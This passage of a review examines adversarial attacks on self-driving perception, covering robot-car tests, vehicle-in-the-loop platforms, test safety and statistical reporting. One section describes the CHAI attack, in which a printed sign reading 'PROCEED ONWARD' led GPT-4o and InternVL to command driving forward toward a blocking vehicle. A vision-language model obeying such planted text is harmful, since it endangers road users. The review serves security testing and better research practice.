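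A neural network took the lower half of each camera image and output a target point on the road, which a controller converted into steering and speed. Each 13-second run had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack. The team made ten runs for each attack and ten without an attack.

| Attack | Where it entered | Mean steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
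| None | – | 0.018 | – |
| Lane lines from a projector | The road | 0.274 | None |
| Calculated pixel changes, one step (FGSM) | Image, in software | 0.272 | 21% |
| Calculated pixel changes, ten steps (PGD) | Image, in software | 0.419 | 69% |
| Random noise | Image, in software | 0.196 | 1% |
| Synthetic road images | Image, in software | 0.342 | 1% |
| Replaced steering target | Between network and controller | 0.723 | 0% |
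| Delayed images | Image timing | 0.067 | 75% |
| Dropped images | Image timing | 0.083 | 75% |

The deviation is the absolute difference from the average steering value in normal runs, measured on the software's own scale rather than in degrees. Of the attacks, only the projected lane lines reached the robot through its camera. The others work only if someone has already broken into its software, so they are more like the gamepad demonstration with the Tesla than the one with stickers on the road.

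The projected lines caused about 15 times the normal steering deviation. The published 95% confidence interval, 0.23 to 0.32, looks too narrow, since ten runs with the stated spread would give about 0.18 to 0.36. The effect on steering is still convincing because even the wider range is far above the normal value. However, the deviation is an absolute difference, so it does not show whether the robot turned in the direction of the false lines.

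The team did not measure the robot's path, lane departures or collisions. This matters most for the delayed images, because a robot that receives images late could enter a bend with its wheels straight and leave the track, even though its steering deviates little from the average. The small numbers in the last two rows are therefore weak evidence that such attacks are harmless.

The PGD attack ran on the robot's own computer and made each processing step take about 35 times as long. The large steering deviation may therefore come partly from the altered images and partly from the overloaded computer. An attacker who prepared a physical object in advance would alter the images without slowing the computer.

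### A printed instruction to proceed

Researchers have also used small cars to test attacks on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. The attack in *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) puts a readable instruction in the scene, and the model treats it as guidance on how to drive. In one example, a small vehicle blocking the way carried a sign that read "PROCEED ONWARD".

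The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL, which anyone can download and run. They tested both models with DriveLM, a method in which a model answers questions about a street scene before choosing an action, and with a version of DriveLM adapted for a small robotic car. The robotic car should have stopped for a vehicle ahead.

| Test | Images | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | Street photographs with a digital sign | 81.8% | 54.7% |
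| Robotic car, no sign | Photographs from its camera | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | Photographs from its camera | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | Photographs from its camera | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The 81.8% is the share of answers that matched the attacker's chosen command on images from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The figure does not come from tests on the robotic car, and no vehicle moved in response to the answers.

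The robotic car's results are harder to classify, though the percentages are best read as open-loop results with a real camera and a printed sign. Burbano and colleagues describe the setting as closed-loop and write that an attack succeeds if the command makes the car move forward and collide. But they say they evaluated the attack by photographing the scene under different conditions, their formula for success counts the model's outputs, and they don't report a number of collisions.

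The control condition could also have been better. For the tests without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that held the signs. A blank sheet of paper in the same position would have separated the effect of the words from the effect of adding an object. GPT-4o's results differed so much between the two conditions that the words are still the most likely explanation, especially since its answers mentioned them.

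In those answers, GPT-4o noticed the vehicle and acknowledged a possible collision, then concluded from the sign that going forward was safe. Better object detection would not correct that decision, but a separate emergency braking system might, because it could stop for the obstacle regardless of the text.

### A real vehicle on a simulated road

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing puts a full-size car's tyres, brakes and steering back into the experiment and simulates what is around it. In a complete version, the cycle works like this:

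1. A simulator generates the traffic, the attack and the sensor data.
2. The driving software processes the data and sends commands.
3. A real vehicle carries out the commands in an open space.
4. Instruments measure where the vehicle went, and the simulator moves its virtual counterpart to match.
5. The simulator generates new sensor data for that position.

Without the fourth step, the real vehicle only copies a simulated one, and any slip or delay has no effect on the software's next decision. The Toyota in the dirty road patch study had a different limitation, because it replayed saved lane data while its collision sensors observed a real road.

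*MetAdv* describes a three-layer platform for such tests. The top layer controls the attacks and the evaluation, the middle layer runs the traffic and virtual sensors in CARLA, and the bottom layer passes control commands to a physical vehicle. The platform includes 23 attacks that alter sensor data digitally and 10 "physical" attacks. In the simulator, the physical attacks are computer-generated camouflage on virtual objects, so they don't show whether real paint would fool a real camera.

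The platform's description lists support for two small laboratory vehicles, JetBot and LIMO, and for commercial cars including Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y and the Xiaomi SU7. It mentions "physical vehicle feedback" but does not specify which measurements return to the simulator. It also does not explain how simulated images would reach the driving software in a Tesla, which normally receives images from the car's own cameras.

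The paper contains no vehicle results, such as braking distances, steering measurements or collision rates. According to the paper, the platform can record every time a human driver takes over, so researchers can compare how often this happens with different systems. That would be useful evidence about supervised driving, but a cautious driver would take over more often than a relaxed one, even with the same software.

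The closest published vehicle tests use the same two laboratory robots. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which shares five authors with the platform paper, tested each robot on three routes, with and without adversarial patches. Under attack, the JetBot drove past a stop sign and the LIMO crashed into another small vehicle. *CHAI* does not report driving outcomes like these. However, the patches were real objects in front of the robots, so the drives were tests of small cars and don't show that a simulated road works as a substitute.

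Other mixed platforms use "adversarial" in a different sense. In *VP-AutoTest* (2025), adversarial testing means making the surrounding virtual vehicles drive more aggressively when the test car copes well. This can reveal dangerous planning decisions, but it doesn't test attacks on the car's sensors or perception.

### From a small car to a full-size one

The first part of the chain, from camera image to network output, carries over best to a full-size car, because the same network produces the same output from the same image on any vehicle. Small-car tests also include camera noise, changing viewpoints and processing delays, all of which can defeat an attack that worked on digital images. However, a small car rarely gives the network the image it would receive on a road.

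Camera height is one reason. For a flat marking on the ground, a simple camera model gives:

height in image ≈ focal length × camera height × marking length / distance²

At the same distance, a road marking looks almost nine times flatter through a camera 15 centimetres above the floor than through a windscreen camera at 1.3 metres. Researchers can correct this by shrinking the road in proportion, as Sato and colleagues did with their paper road, but they can't scale down sunlight, rain or the grain of asphalt.

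An attack on a screen can also look larger to the camera than it would on a road. A phone screen 15 centimetres wide and half a metre from the camera fills as much of the view as a screen 3.6 metres wide, which is wider than a truck, would at 12 metres, the following distance in the JackZebra simulation. Sun and colleagues don't give the distance between their small cars, so it's unclear whether their patches had this advantage.

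Speed is harder to scale, because no single speed preserves both how the view changes and how the car brakes. A one-tenth-scale car driving at 1.5 metres per second, within the range in the Cal Poly Pomona tests, covers as many of its own lengths per second as a full-size car at 54 km/h. But braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so with equally hard braking, the small car stops in 16 centimetres and the full-size car in 16 metres. Measured in car lengths, the small car's braking distance matches that of a full-size car at 17 km/h. A late detection that leaves the small car plenty of room to stop could therefore cause a crash at full scale.

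A full-size car's brakes take time to build up pressure, and its suspension and tyres delay its response to steering. Its mass makes little difference to braking distance in theory, because a heavier car needs more braking force but its tyres also press harder on the road. A collision between robots is almost no guide to how serious a collision between full-size cars would be, because a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 km/h has more than 60,000 times the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram robot at 1.5 metres per second.

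The steering angles don't transfer directly either. If the DonkeyCar's average of 20.5 degrees refers to its front wheels, the same angle would give a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase a turning radius of about 7 metres. At 50 km/h, that turn would require a sideways acceleration of 2.7 times gravity, far more than road tyres can provide. A full-size car would skid, or its software would limit the command. As the openpilot steering limit showed, a smaller angle can still take a car out of its lane if the error persists, so the direction of the DonkeyCar's turn is more informative than the size of the angle.

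Software differences can make a robot easier or harder to attack than a full-size car. The Cal Poly Pomona team trained its network on images from its own track, so an attack that fooled it might fail against a network trained on more varied images. A full-size car may also have a tracker, a steering limit or emergency braking that a robot lacks. But these additions can introduce their own weaknesses, as the attack on object trackers showed, so a robot's resistance to an attack does not prove that a full-size car would be safe from it.

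The Cal Poly Pomona team says its results may not transfer to larger vehicles partly because of sensor fusion, since its robots relied on a single camera. How much other sensors would help depends on the error. Radar or LiDAR could detect the vehicle that GPT-4o chose to drive towards, but neither would flag a wrong turn onto an empty road, where there is nothing to hit. Satellite positioning could reveal that the car had left its route, but the simulated victims in the JackZebra study already had a satellite receiver, and the attack still diverted them. Extra sensors help only if the software acts when their readings conflict with the camera's.

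## Keeping the tests safe, and what slow speeds and few runs cost

A successful attack on a full-size car could send it into a barrier, a pedestrian or oncoming traffic, whereas a small robot car can hit an obstacle without much danger to anyone. Researchers testing full-size cars therefore have to limit what the car can hit and how fast it can go. These limits make the test possible, but they reduce how much researchers can learn from it about ordinary driving.

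### Keeping people out of the way

For their LiDAR trials, Sato and colleagues rented a private road for exclusive use and watched the area to keep people off it. A closed site protects people who don't know about the test and can't prepare for it. The team that projected a pedestrian in front of a Tesla got permission to close a road. Sun and colleagues drove their radar test car in an open parking lot, and the Toyota with the replayed lane data ran on a rarely used dead-end road.

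Jing and colleagues don't say whether other vehicles could have entered the junction where the Tesla followed stickers into the oncoming lane. If any could, the test put strangers at risk of a head-on crash.

Sato and colleagues also ran the trials with the Autoware-driven PIXKIT only at night for safety, presumably because fewer people were nearby. This limits the result, because infrared light from the sun can interfere with both the LiDAR and the equipment aimed at it. In one of the team's daytime recordings, a street light reflecting the sun appeared brighter than the LiDAR in the aiming camera's image. The final tracking method coped with that reflection, but the team demonstrated the crash into the mock car only at night.

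### Stopping the car

In the high-speed LiDAR trials, a licensed driver controlled the car throughout, so a detection error could not make it brake or swerve. When software drives, someone has to be ready to take over, and the timing affects the result. If a safety driver grabs the wheel at the first sign of a swerve, researchers can't tell whether the car would have recovered. They can avoid this by deciding in advance when the driver will take over, such as when a wheel crosses the lane line. The test can then show that the car left its lane, but whether it would have crashed is still a prediction.

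An emergency stop should work independently of the driving software, because the attack may have misled that software. Sato and colleagues don't state whether anyone rode in the PIXKIT or how a person could have stopped it. The vehicle's low speed was a strong precaution. If a person takes 1.3 seconds to react and the vehicle then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it stops in about 2 metres from 5 km/h and 68 metres from 60 km/h.

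### Obstacles, lasers and radio signals

A soft obstacle makes a collision less dangerous, but it has to look real to the car's sensors. The inflatable mock car in the LiDAR trials was realistic enough that the PIXKIT stopped for it when there was no attack. It might not work for a car with radar, because thin fabric reflects radio waves much more weakly than metal does.

In the high-speed trials, the obstacle was a real person, who stood 2 metres to the side of the lane for safety. A detector can still miss someone there, so this position works for testing detection, but it would work less well for testing braking because a car can safely pass a person at the roadside without stopping.

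The attack laser was an eye hazard. People can't see its infrared light, so they don't blink or look away as they would from a bright lamp. Sato and colleagues gave protective goggles to participants the laser might reach. Each of their two beams was 60 centimetres wide, much wider than the sensor on the roof, so some of the light could have fallen on the car or passed beyond it. The participants' goggles don't protect passers-by, which is another reason to close the road. The team does not report the laser's safety class or the exposure at eye level.

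Radio attacks need different limits. Sun and colleagues placed transmitters at the roadside, where a signal meant for one car's radar could also reach other vehicles. False satellite signals can affect every receiver in range, including phones. Radio regulators therefore restrict who may transmit, on which frequencies and at what power. A test report should state what permission the team had and how the team kept the signal within the site.

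Researchers can avoid transmitting spoofing signals by changing the sensor data in software. Shen and colleagues describe studies that represent satellite spoofing as a false position and LiDAR spoofing as added points. In a real car, this method could show how the vehicle responds to false data, but not whether an attacker could produce the same data from the roadside.

### Ethics review and disclosure

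University ethics boards review research on human subjects, which doesn't include every experiment that could injure someone. Sato and colleagues write that their study did not require this review because they did not analyse data from human subjects. Instead, they followed the test site authorities' advice on protecting the drivers and the people at the roadside.

By contrast, Shen and colleagues report an ethics exemption for asking five winning teams in a simulated hacking competition what they thought of the software. So the ethics rules covered a request for feedback but apparently not a test with a laser, a moving car and a person at the roadside. The LiDAR team may have applied the rules correctly, but an independent safety review would be more relevant to these risks.

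Telling manufacturers about an attack protects people after the test. Sato and colleagues informed companies developing Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles before publication, partly because commercial cars may have countermeasures that outsiders don't know about. Jing and colleagues sent Tesla the details of their attack and videos of the result. A manufacturer can also improve the evidence by repeating the drive with access to the car's internal records. Tesla confirmed that the stickers changed the car's behaviour, but the published exchange contains no account of Tesla's own runs.

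### Two vehicles built for this work

Shen and colleagues, most of whom worked at the University of California, Irvine, or at Baidu, created a shared test platform called PASS. Shen and colleagues list two vehicles for it on the project website:

| | Lincoln MKZ | Vehicle-sized chassis |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Drive-by-wire | Drive-by-wire |
| Manual safeguard or control | Emergency-stop switch | Remote controller |
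| LiDAR | One with 32 layers | Several, with 16 to 64 layers |
| Cameras | Five, including a Mobileye 630 | Several short-range and one long-range |
| Radar | Two long-range | Two, for the front and back |
| Position and motion | Satellite receiver and inertial sensors | Satellite receiver and inertial sensors, accurate to centimetres |
| Other sensors | None listed | Twelve ultrasonic probes |

Both vehicles also carry an industrial computer with a powerful graphics processor to run the driving software. The chassis measures 2.7 by 1.5 metres. The website calls this "full-vehicle size", but these are probably the distances between the wheels, which match those of popular cars. The chassis can therefore turn like a car, but without a car's body its mass, and perhaps its braking, will differ.

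Ordinary satellite positioning is too coarse to measure a lane departure. Centimetre-level positioning lets researchers plot the car's path with and without the attack and measure when the two paths diverge.

The Lincoln has the same model of LiDAR as the PIXKIT and also has cameras and radar. Repeating the removal attack on the Lincoln could show whether the other sensors would make the car stop. Running the test once with all the sensors and once with LiDAR alone would separate the effect of sensor fusion from that of changing vehicles.

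Sato and colleagues spent about $2,300 on LiDAR attack equipment and about $11,400 on laboratory instruments and a laptop. Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable vehicle at $250,000, about 18 times that total. A criminal could therefore afford an attack that most university groups cannot afford to test properly.

### Why combine simulation with real cars

Shen and colleagues compare simulators and real vehicles on six criteria: fidelity, affordability, safety, flexibility, efficiency and reproducibility. They rate real vehicles higher only on fidelity, meaning how closely the test matches real driving. They therefore designed PASS mainly around simulation. It uses real vehicles to improve the simulator, for instance by calibrating its sensor models, and to test scenarios that are easy to set up safely.

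*PASS*, a workshop paper by Hu, Shen and colleagues, describes a prototype of the platform that covered 45 stop-sign scenarios and almost 1,000 traffic-light scenarios. Running 1,000 scenarios ten times each on a test track, at five minutes per run including the reset, would take more than 800 hours, or about 100 eight-hour days.

More than 100 teams took part in two competitions that used the prototype. In one challenge, they had to design a pattern that would make a simulated car crash into a truck. One pattern fooled the object detector more than 60% of the time but didn't cause a crash, because the tracker still followed the truck. The teams could not have safely tested so many attempts on a real car. But the simulation software needed so much computing power that two of the five winning teams asked for an online version.

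Hu and colleagues also argue that results are comparable only if researchers use the same scenarios and calculate success the same way. Their example is braking distance, which differs greatly between highways and local roads. Common conditions are easier to enforce in a shared simulator than on separate test tracks.

Shen and colleagues offer three reasons to accept the simulator's lower fidelity. Their detector responded similarly to an altered stop sign in real and simulated drives. Simulators are also improving, because the whole industry needs them. Finally, a practical attack should work in different environments, including a simulator.

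The first reason supports using PASS to study how a detector responds to signs. But according to the project website, the team compared all 20 real drives with a single simulated one. Also, correlation measures only whether two values rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If the simulated detector's confidence were always 0.2 higher, the correlation would still be perfect, yet the simulated car might detect a sign that the real car missed.

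The third reason is weaker, because a simulator may leave out the physical effect that an attack exploits. An attack that overwhelms a LiDAR with laser pulses could work on a real road but fail in a simulator that doesn't model how the sensor handles them. An attack's poor performance in simulation is useful evidence only if the simulator reproduces the relevant part of the sensor. Using real vehicles to calibrate sensor models, as Shen and colleagues propose, would help to establish whether it does.

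### How low speed changes a steering test

Suppose an attack holds a car's front wheels 0.5 degrees to the left of where they should be, and nothing corrects the error. By the steering formula used earlier for the dirty road patch, a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase moves 0.9 metres sideways after travelling about 24 metres on a straight road. This is enough for a car 1.8 metres wide to reach the edge of a lane 3.6 metres wide. The formula doesn't include speed, so in this simple model the car follows the same path whether it is driving at 5 or 60 km/h. What changes is the time available to correct the error:

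| Speed | Time to move 0.9 m sideways | Camera images at 20 a second | Braking distance at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h, as in the crash into the mock car | 17 s | 340 | 0.3 m |
| 15 km/h, as in the false-wall test with Autoware | 5.7 s | 113 | 2.9 m |
| 45 km/h, as in the Toyota test | 1.9 s | 38 | 26 m |
| 60 km/h, as in the fastest LiDAR trials | 1.4 s | 28 | 46 m |

The figure of 1.4 seconds at 60 km/h is plausible for an attack on lane keeping. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reports that an early version of the dirty road patch caused a lane departure in as little as 1.3 seconds. That result doesn't confirm the 1.4-second figure, since the speed, lane width and steering error may have differed.

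A driver who takes 1.3 seconds to react would find the car about 76 centimetres off course at 60 km/h, but 0.5 centimetres off course at 5 km/h. A slow test can therefore make human supervision look much more effective than it would be on a main road.

The software also gets more chances to recover at low speed. If it identifies the lane correctly in 5% of images despite the attack, it makes one or two correct detections before the car reaches the line when driving at 60 km/h, and 17 at 5 km/h. Whether these are enough to bring the car back depends on how the software combines them with the incorrect detections.

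Low speed can also help the attacker, because software often limits how quickly the steering wheel can turn. Under the openpilot limit that applied to the dirty road patch, a car would need about 0.3 seconds to turn its front wheels by 0.5 degrees. It would travel 5 metres in that time at 60 km/h but only 40 centimetres at 5 km/h, so the faster car would need a slightly longer attack than the simple formula suggests.

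### Why low speed can help or hinder other attacks

In simulation, a slow approach gave the ShapeShifter pattern time to make the tracker drop a stop sign, but it let the false track created by the attack on object trackers expire too soon.

The LiDAR trials measured the attack's effect at different speeds. Over the last 10 metres before the pedestrian, the detector for the Livox Horizon missed the person in 59% of scans at 10 km/h and 85% at 60 km/h. With the Hesai AT128, the miss rate was 42% at 10 km/h and 27% at 60 km/h. Sato and colleagues found no strong link between speed and attack success for the AT128. With four drives at each speed, chance or small differences in aim could explain much of the variation.

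At 10 scans a second, a sensor scans about 36 times while the car covers those last 10 metres at 10 km/h, and 6 times at 60 km/h. The Horizon's detector would therefore find the pedestrian about 15 times on a slow approach and once on a fast one, and the AT128's about 21 times and 4 times. The slow car would have had more chances to respond with either sensor, even though the miss rates changed in opposite directions.

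A slow car also needs much less room to stop, as the braking distances in the table show. If an obstacle reappears in the sensor data when the car is 10 metres away, a car at 5 km/h can easily stop in time. At the same deceleration, a car at 60 km/h that braked immediately would hit the obstacle at about 53 km/h. A slow test can therefore make a brief attack look harmless when the same attack could cause a serious crash at normal speed.

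Slow tests also understate the danger of unnecessary braking. If two cars are travelling at the same speed and the front one brakes for a false obstacle, a driver behind who brakes equally hard 1.3 seconds later needs a gap of at least 22 metres to avoid a collision at 60 km/h, but less than 2 metres at 5 km/h. A safe stop on an empty test road is weak evidence that the same stop would be safe in traffic.

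Researchers could reduce these uncertainties without going straight to 60 km/h by repeating a closed-loop test at 5, 10 and 15 km/h and checking whether a simulator predicts the change in stopping distance or sideways movement. If it does, its predictions for higher speeds would be more credible, although a new failure could still appear at speeds where steering limits or the tyres' grip start to matter.

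### What ten successful runs can establish

An attack that works every time in a short test may still fail fairly often. If its true success rate is *p* and each run is independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is:

chance of all runs succeeding = pⁿ

To find a one-sided 95% lower bound, researchers look for the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all successful | Lower bound on the true success rate |
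|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

An attack that succeeds in all ten of its test runs could still fail about one time in four, and one that succeeds in all three of its runs could fail more often than it works. The Tesla sticker trials and the PIXKIT runs have no published run count, so readers can't calculate a bound on the failure rate for either.

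Researchers need fewer runs to show that an attack causes failures than to estimate its success rate, provided they also drive without the attack. Suppose a car hits an obstacle in all ten attack runs and in none of ten normal runs, with the order chosen at random. If the attack had no effect, the chance that all ten collisions would fall on the attack runs would be 1 in 184,756. With three runs of each kind, the chance of the same pattern would be 1 in 20. The Toyota test had ten runs of each kind.

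The lower bounds assume independent runs, which is optimistic for tests made in one afternoon with the same car, attack equipment and starting position. One aiming error might affect every run. Repeating the test on another day, or setting up the equipment again before each run, would make the runs more independent.

Measurements within a run depend on each other even more. A rough formula for the number of independent measurements is:

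effective number = total scans / (1 + (scans per run − 1) × correlation)

At 60 km/h, each 10-metre stretch in the LiDAR trials contained about 24 scans, six from each of four drives. If the correlation between scans from the same drive were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the 24 scans would provide about as much information as seven independent ones. More scans from the same four drives would add little, so a fifth drive would be more informative.

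### What a test report should state

Much of the uncertainty in the published tests comes from missing details that would fit in a few lines. A useful report should include:

- The actuators that the software commanded, and what a person operated. The steering, throttle and brakes each need an entry, because "autonomous mode" can mean different things in different cars.
- Every intervention, with its time and the rule for taking over. Without this, a reader can't tell whether the car slowed down by itself or a cautious driver touched the brake.
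- Runs without the attack, using the same car, route, speed and obstacles. For a sticker or patch, a harmless object of the same size is a better comparison than an empty road.
- All attack runs, including failed and abandoned ones. With nine successes in ten runs, the lower bound falls from 74% to 61%, so leaving out one failure makes a considerable difference.
- The software version, hardware version and settings. Without a version number, nobody can repeat the test on the same software or tell whether a later update fixed the problem.
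- The measured speed and the definition of success. A plot of speed and position against time would often answer both questions.

Researchers should count a run as a failure if the attack equipment loses its target, because a real attacker would face the same problem. They can exclude a run if the test car's recording computer crashes, provided they report the exclusion. They should set these rules before the first run, because it is tempting to blame the equipment after a failed attack.

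Sharing more data would also help others check the results. In their survey, Shen and colleagues found public source code for only 7 of 34 papers from security conferences and only 1 of 12 papers on sensor attacks. They ask researchers to publish hardware designs and detailed procedures, and point to an early LiDAR spoofing study that another group could build on because its details were published.

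Publishing a complete attack design can also help criminals, so a team may have good reason to wait until manufacturers have responded. That reason applies much less to logs of the car's speed, position, and steering and brake commands, which would let other researchers check what happened without showing anyone how to build the attack.
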